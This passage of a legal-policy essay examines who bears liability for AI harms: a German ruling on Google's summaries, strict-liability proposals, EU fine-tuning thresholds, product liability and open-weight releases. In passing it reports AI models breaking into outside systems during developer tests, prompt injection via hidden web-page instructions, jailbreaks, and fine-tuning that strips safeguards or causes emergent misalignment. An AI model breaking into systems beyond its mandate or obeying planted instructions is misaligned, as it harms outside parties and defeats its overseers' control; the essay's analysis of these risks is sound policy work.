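The US cases above are mostly about what caused a harm and who could have foreseen it. The German court asked whose statement the summary was. It treated Google as the speaker because producing the summaries was Google's business, regardless of whether the summary expressed any disposition of the model.

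On this approach, manipulation by outsiders would probably be a weak excuse. A newspaper that prints a lie has still published it, even if a source fooled the reporter. If someone planted false claims on a web page and Google's system repeated them, the summary would still be a product of Google's business. The ruling wasn't about manipulation, however, and manipulation by a user would be a harder case. If a user gets a chatbot to call his neighbour a thief and then posts the result, the user has spread the claim, although the company's model produced it.

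Schneier proposes more broadly that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company is liable when the writers it employs make mistakes, so it should also be liable when software doing the same work makes them. The comparison with employees also suggests that it should matter who did the manipulating. If a con artist deceives a bank clerk, who then gives a customer bad advice, the bank can't shift responsibility to the con artist, but the customer has little ground for complaint if she deceived the clerk herself.

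Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot an honest question. If he had pretended to be the airline's chief executive to get it to promise him free flights for life, the tribunal would surely have rejected his claim. So manipulation is a much better defence against a claim by the manipulator than against a claim by anyone else. This is bad for B, since the person who lost her savings had told no lies.

An American court might not follow the German one, because Section 230 protects a service from liability, but only when the information came from someone else. Schneier argues that Google's summaries fall outside it because the AI rewrites what it finds. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the reach of Section 230 as one of the open questions in the cases against OpenAI.

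Google could face a lot of liability if the ruling stands. Schneier calculates that it produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. The real number is lower because he assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of 16,000 a second would be a lot of false statements.

### Proposals for stricter liability

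No user had manipulated the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into outside systems during tests, so neither company could blame a jailbreak. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's suit against OpenAI now includes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

In autumn 2026 several US senators from both parties called for the makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. They argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

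Such liability could still require proof of fault, or it could be strict. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. US courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Porcaro would put advanced AI in the same category, calling it "ultrahazardous" in the title of an essay on the Hugging Face break-in.

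The economic argument for strict liability is about the risk that remains even when a company is careful. Suppose a well-run test of a hacking agent still has a 1% chance of doing $100 million of damage to outsiders, so the expected damage is $1 million per test. If the company is liable only for negligence, it pays none of this, and outsiders bear the risk of a test they didn't know about. If it is strictly liable, it has a reason to run the test only when the results are worth more than $1 million to it. Strict liability also helps victims who can't prove negligence because the evidence is on the company's servers.

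There are several arguments against automatic liability. The traditional rule for dangerous activities doesn't fit things in common use, and AI is now in common use. A small company may be unable to get insurance against everything strangers might do with its model, while a large one can treat the payments as a business expense. A company that is automatically liable for an incident also has more reason to keep quiet about it, and much of what outsiders know about the 2026 incidents comes from the developers' own reports. Criminal liability for serious offences normally requires intent or at least recklessness, and a developer whose model was jailbroken may have had neither.

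Strict liability is easier to justify for a developer's own tests than for jailbreaks. In a test, the developer chooses the task, builds the environment and decides when to begin, and the test can cause harm without anyone else doing anything wrong. With a jailbreak, someone else has chosen to misuse the model, and strict liability would treat a developer with excellent safeguards like one with none. A negligence rule can distinguish between them, and so can product liability, at least if courts count weak safeguards as a design defect.

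Even strict liability wouldn't necessarily remove the manipulation defence. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, someone carrying on an unusually dangerous activity is liable even if a third person's innocent, negligent or reckless act unexpectedly causes the harm. That would cover a user who carelessly gave an agent the wrong target. The rule has no provision for a third person who intends harm, as a state-sponsored hacker does. If Congress wants developers to be liable for what deliberate attackers do with their models, it will have to write that into the law.

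## Who is legally responsible after a third party has altered the weights?

A jailbroken model still runs on its developer's weights, but company B's assistant ran on weights that company A never had, so A could fairly ask why it should be responsible for them. The law treats a company's duties to regulators, such as documenting and testing a model, separately from its liability to people the model injures. The European Union has different rules for each, and B could count as the maker of the altered model under one set but not the other.

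### The one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must document the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider is roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify who is responsible once someone else has fine-tuned the model.

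The European Commission (2025) filled this gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A fine-tuner, or "downstream modifier", becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As an indication that a change is significant, the Commission uses the amount of computation:

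C(modification) > C(original) / 3.

If the fine-tuner can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. It is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise.

A fine-tuner that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the fine-tuner must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

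Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that Company A remains the provider of its original model, so both companies may have duties. If Company B fine-tunes the model through A's interface, it may be unclear which company counts as the modifier. The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor in deciding this.

According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer's further training of its own model never creates a new model, however much computation it takes. For example, the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Under the guidelines, the two are one model with one provider. If another company had done the same training on K3's published weights, it might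 have become the provider of a new model.

A developer that releases its model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model, unless the model has systemic risk. It still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. Many "open" models may not qualify for this exemption. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that companies earning over $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to K3 as a service. The Commission's list of disqualifying licence terms includes separate commercial licences for specific uses.

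The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can revise the guidelines at any time, though its website showed no revision as of May 2026.

### What 6,000 examples cost

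The Commission suggests estimating the computation for many language models as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose A's model has 32 billion weights and A trained it on 18 trillion tokens. That took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, a third of which is 1.15 × 10^24. B then fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 400 tokens each, or 2.4 million tokens, which takes about 4.6 × 10^17 operations.

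| B's knowledge of A's training | Threshold (operations) | B's fine-tuning is below it by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| B knows or can estimate the total | 1.15 × 10^24 | 2.5 million |
| B can do neither, and A's model doesn't have systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 72,000 |

The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. To reach the threshold, B would have to train on 6 trillion tokens, or 15 billion examples of this length. Yet about 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o recommend crimes in answer to some unrelated questions. Conversely, a company could become a provider by training a model on 6 trillion tokens of ordinary scientific text, without making the model any less honest or cautious. The amount of computation is therefore a very poor guide to how a model's behaviour has changed.

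The Commission chose this rule because it expects a modification this large to change what a model can do, and to use enough data to make a new copyright policy and data summary worthwhile. It made the threshold relative because the same data takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat small and large models differently. In a separate FAQ, the Commission says the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects more to do so as fine-tuners use more computation.

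These are fairly good reasons for most models. Even if B had counted as a provider, it would only have had to describe its training data, and that description wouldn't have shown whether its assistant believed dishonest advisers. B can also easily estimate computation before training starts, but it can't know how its model's behaviour will change until it has trained and tested the model.

The threshold is harder to defend for models with systemic risk, because their providers have to test for dangers and reduce them. The Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. But a developer can't foresee every small modification either, and a small one may be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

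The threshold in the guidelines is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that a modification that used little compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. However, its FAQ says fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. A fine-tuner well below it would have good reason to complain if the Commission treated it as a provider.

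### Changing a high-risk system or its purpose

The AI Act has a different test for high-risk AI systems, which include AI used in regulated products and in decisions about people's jobs or credit. Here the Act regulates the finished system rather than the underlying model. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

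- puts its own name on the system;
- substantially modifies it;
- changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. Standard Intelligence's *Provider deployer distinction*, a guide from a compliance vendor, says the most common trigger is fine-tuning a general-purpose model for a particular high-risk use. The test doesn't depend on how much computation the modification uses, so fine-tuning on 6,000 examples could be enough.

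B's assistant recommends investments, which probably isn't a high-risk use under the Act. If a bank retrained it to decide who gets a loan, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system. The bank would then have to manage the risks, test the system for accuracy and arrange human oversight, and B would have to give the bank the necessary information. The bank's duties would depend on how the system could affect loan applicants, which makes more sense than basing them on how long the training took.

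Most of this has yet to take effect. The EU has postponed the duties until December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until August 2028 for those covered by product rules (Barnes & Thornburg, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported that the EU's AI Office was still working on guidance about what counts as a substantial modification.

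### Who pays when an altered model injures someone

Neither of these rules compensates anyone. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation for injuries and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (A May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December, which had left products placed on the market that day under neither the old rules nor the new.) According to Product Law Perspective (2026), the new rules also cover an older product if someone substantially modifies it later. A model released in 2025 could therefore be covered once a company fine-tunes it and sells the result in 2027.

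The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product has to pay for the harm the defect causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The directive covers injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the customer who lost her savings would need another legal basis for her claim.

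Suppose instead that B had fine-tuned A's model to advise patients on drug doses, and its bad advice put one of them in hospital. B is a manufacturer because it sells the product under its own name. Even a company that only republished the altered weights could be one, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

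1. It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part the modification didn't affect. This is easy to apply when a workshop fits new brakes to a bicycle and the frame snaps, but a language model doesn't have parts in the same way. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, and any of them may contribute to an answer. The modifier could show that the original model gives the same bad advice. That would be good evidence that the defect was already there, but it is less clear that it would prove the defect was in a part the fine-tuning didn't affect.

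B might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The directive allows this defence, but the test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what B knew. Since the discovery of emergent misalignment, it would be hard to argue that wider problems from fine-tuning on narrow bad data were unforeseeable.

A can usually escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when it released its model. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which includes modifications that it "authorises or consents to". Most licences for published weights expressly allow people to modify them, so the patient could argue that A consents to whatever B does. A could reply that, according to the directive's introductory notes in the version from the Council of the EU, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of other companies' components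 merely by failing to prohibit it. A general permission to modify is more than a failure to prohibit, but a court would probably be reluctant to hold that it always counts as control, because A would then be liable for defects that strangers added to copies it had never seen.

If B fine-tunes the model on A's servers, A has clearly authorised the change. A can also supply updates, which is another form of control under the directive. A is therefore more exposed to liability when it hosts the model than when it publishes the weights. This is mostly fair because a host can also do more to prevent harm, but it gives developers a legal reason to give up control.

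### Third parties and hobbyists under the directive

An outsider's contribution doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes for a defective product. If someone hides an instruction on a web page and B's assistant follows it and recommends a dangerous dose, B may still have to pay the patient in full. The Council's text gives a similar example, in which a third party exploits a cybersecurity weakness. This rule is stricter than American law, where the misuse defence can clear a company entirely. A court may reduce or refuse the patient's compensation if she was at fault herself, for example by tricking the assistant into recommending too much of a painkiller.

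The patient still has to show that the product was defective, so B would argue that the public can't expect an assistant to resist every possible attack. A would have a stronger argument if a criminal stripped the safeguards from its published weights. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the public is hardly entitled to expect safeguards that can't be removed. The directive would help the patient somewhat by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove.

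The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and posts it for free is therefore probably exempt. If a company builds the hobbyist's model into a product, the company is liable for the model's defects, even though it may know little about them.

The position of a large developer that gives away its weights is less certain. Giving something away can still be a commercial activity, and a company may publish weights to attract customers to its paid services. It is also unclear whether weights alone count as software. The Council's text excludes mere information and source code, and a file of learned numbers is not clearly either one.

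### American rules on derivative models

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for other people's versions of their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of one counted as a "derivative" of the original unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative.

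Under the Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner below the EU's threshold has no provider duties for its changes, and nobody else takes them on. SB 1047 would have left less of a gap, because the original developer would have kept some responsibility for models fine-tuned below the bill's threshold. Many developers of open models objected that they couldn't control strangers' copies. Newsom instead objected that the bill was based on a model's size and cost rather than whether people used it in risky settings, and so could give the public a false sense of security.

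SB 53, which California passed in 2025, has no separate rule for derivative models. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. Suppose A trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and B briefly fine-tuned it. B is now a frontier developer if A's training counts towards B's total, but not if only B's own training counts. Counting only B's training seems more sensible, since counting A's as well would turn many hobbyists into frontier developers. Either way, only companies with over $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework.

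New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's definition of a frontier model. It has the same revenue threshold, so it would rarely apply to a small fine-tuner.

| Rule | What makes a fine-tuner responsible | Are 6,000 bad examples enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | A significant change, indicated by a third of the original computation | Almost certainly not |
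| AI Act, high-risk systems | A change that affects compliance, or a new high-risk purpose | They can be |
| Product Liability Directive | Selling the altered model under its own name, or supplying it after a substantial modification | They can be, if the result injures someone |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | No, the original developer would have kept its duties |
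| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations in total, with most duties only for large companies | Only if the original training counts towards the total |

None of these American laws determines who must compensate an injured person. AB 316 stops anyone who modified a system from using its autonomy as a defence, but otherwise ordinary tort law applies, and courts have long applied it to machines that customers altered. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory owner had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for a substantial alteration that made a safe product dangerous, even though it may have had reason to expect the change. Courts in some other states are more willing to hold a manufacturer liable for foreseeable alterations.

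If someone removed a developer's safeguards, the developer would cite *Robinson*. But New York's courts later decided that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the dangers of foreseeable alterations. If A knew that fine-tuning on advisers' records made its model gullible and didn't warn anyone, A might be liable even though B did the fine-tuning.

### What a licence can pass on

Developers also try to assign legal responsibility through their licences. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the software "as is" and disclaims most liability. Meta's Llama licences go further and require a company that uses the models to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over that use. Williams and colleagues take disclaimers about modified models as a sign that developers worry about what others do to their models.

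These terms bind B but not a patient who has never seen them. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. If A and B are both liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, much as in California. The licence then affects who ends up paying, but B's promise to cover A's losses is worth only what B can afford. So a developer can't rely on a licence to protect it from small fine-tuners, who are least able to pay.

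### Should the duties fall upstream or downstream?

Williams and colleagues consider whether governments should regulate fine-tuners directly, for example by making them test altered models for dangerous new capabilities and report incidents. This would put the duty on the company that made the change, but there are many fine-tuners, and some know too little about the original model to test properly. The rules might also drive out small companies, even if large ones could follow them easily. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit any such duties to fine-tuners who could raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

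Governments could instead make the original developers guard against harmful modifications. There are far fewer developers than people who modify their models, and developers usually have more money and expertise. But they can't predict every modification, and they might restrict useful ones to protect themselves. Governments could also avoid new regulation and just clarify how tort law applies or publish voluntary guidance. This would cost little, but it might not do much about the most serious risks.

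Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. They would add duties for fine-tuners only if those measures left too much risk. This order is reasonable for dangers such as help with biological weapons, where a developer can do something useful before release. It is less convincing for B's gullible assistant, because B needed to test only that assistant, while A couldn't have tested its model against every set of training data a stranger might use.

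The best argument for duties on those who release weights is that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model afterwards. One sensible duty would be to test how dangerous fine-tuning could make the model before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Relying on a model to refuse harmful requests isn't enough. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and fine-tuning could remove refusals from a model that had them.

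But strict duties could stop developers from releasing weights at all, and open models also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to decrypt what they had left behind. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". Openness helps most with flaws that people can then fix, and much less with a capability that a criminal already has on a private machine.

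Moonshot took a precaution of this kind with Kimi K3.1 Pro. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing it. It then measured how often different models could exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
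| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The released version is still more than twice as successful as K3, perhaps because much of what makes a model good at programming also makes it good at hacking. An attacker who wanted a slightly better free model could use DeepSeek's, so one developer's restraint achieves little unless others do the same, which is an argument for a common rule. The figures also don't measure how easily someone could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning, which matters more for an open model than its score at release.

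Under the Commission's guidelines, Moonshot couldn't use these cuts to argue that its model has no systemic risk, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for exempting a model. Moonshot could count them towards the risk reduction that the Act requires for models with systemic risk. But a stranger who trained the hacking material back in with a few thousand examples would fall far below the one-third threshold and would probably have no provider duties.
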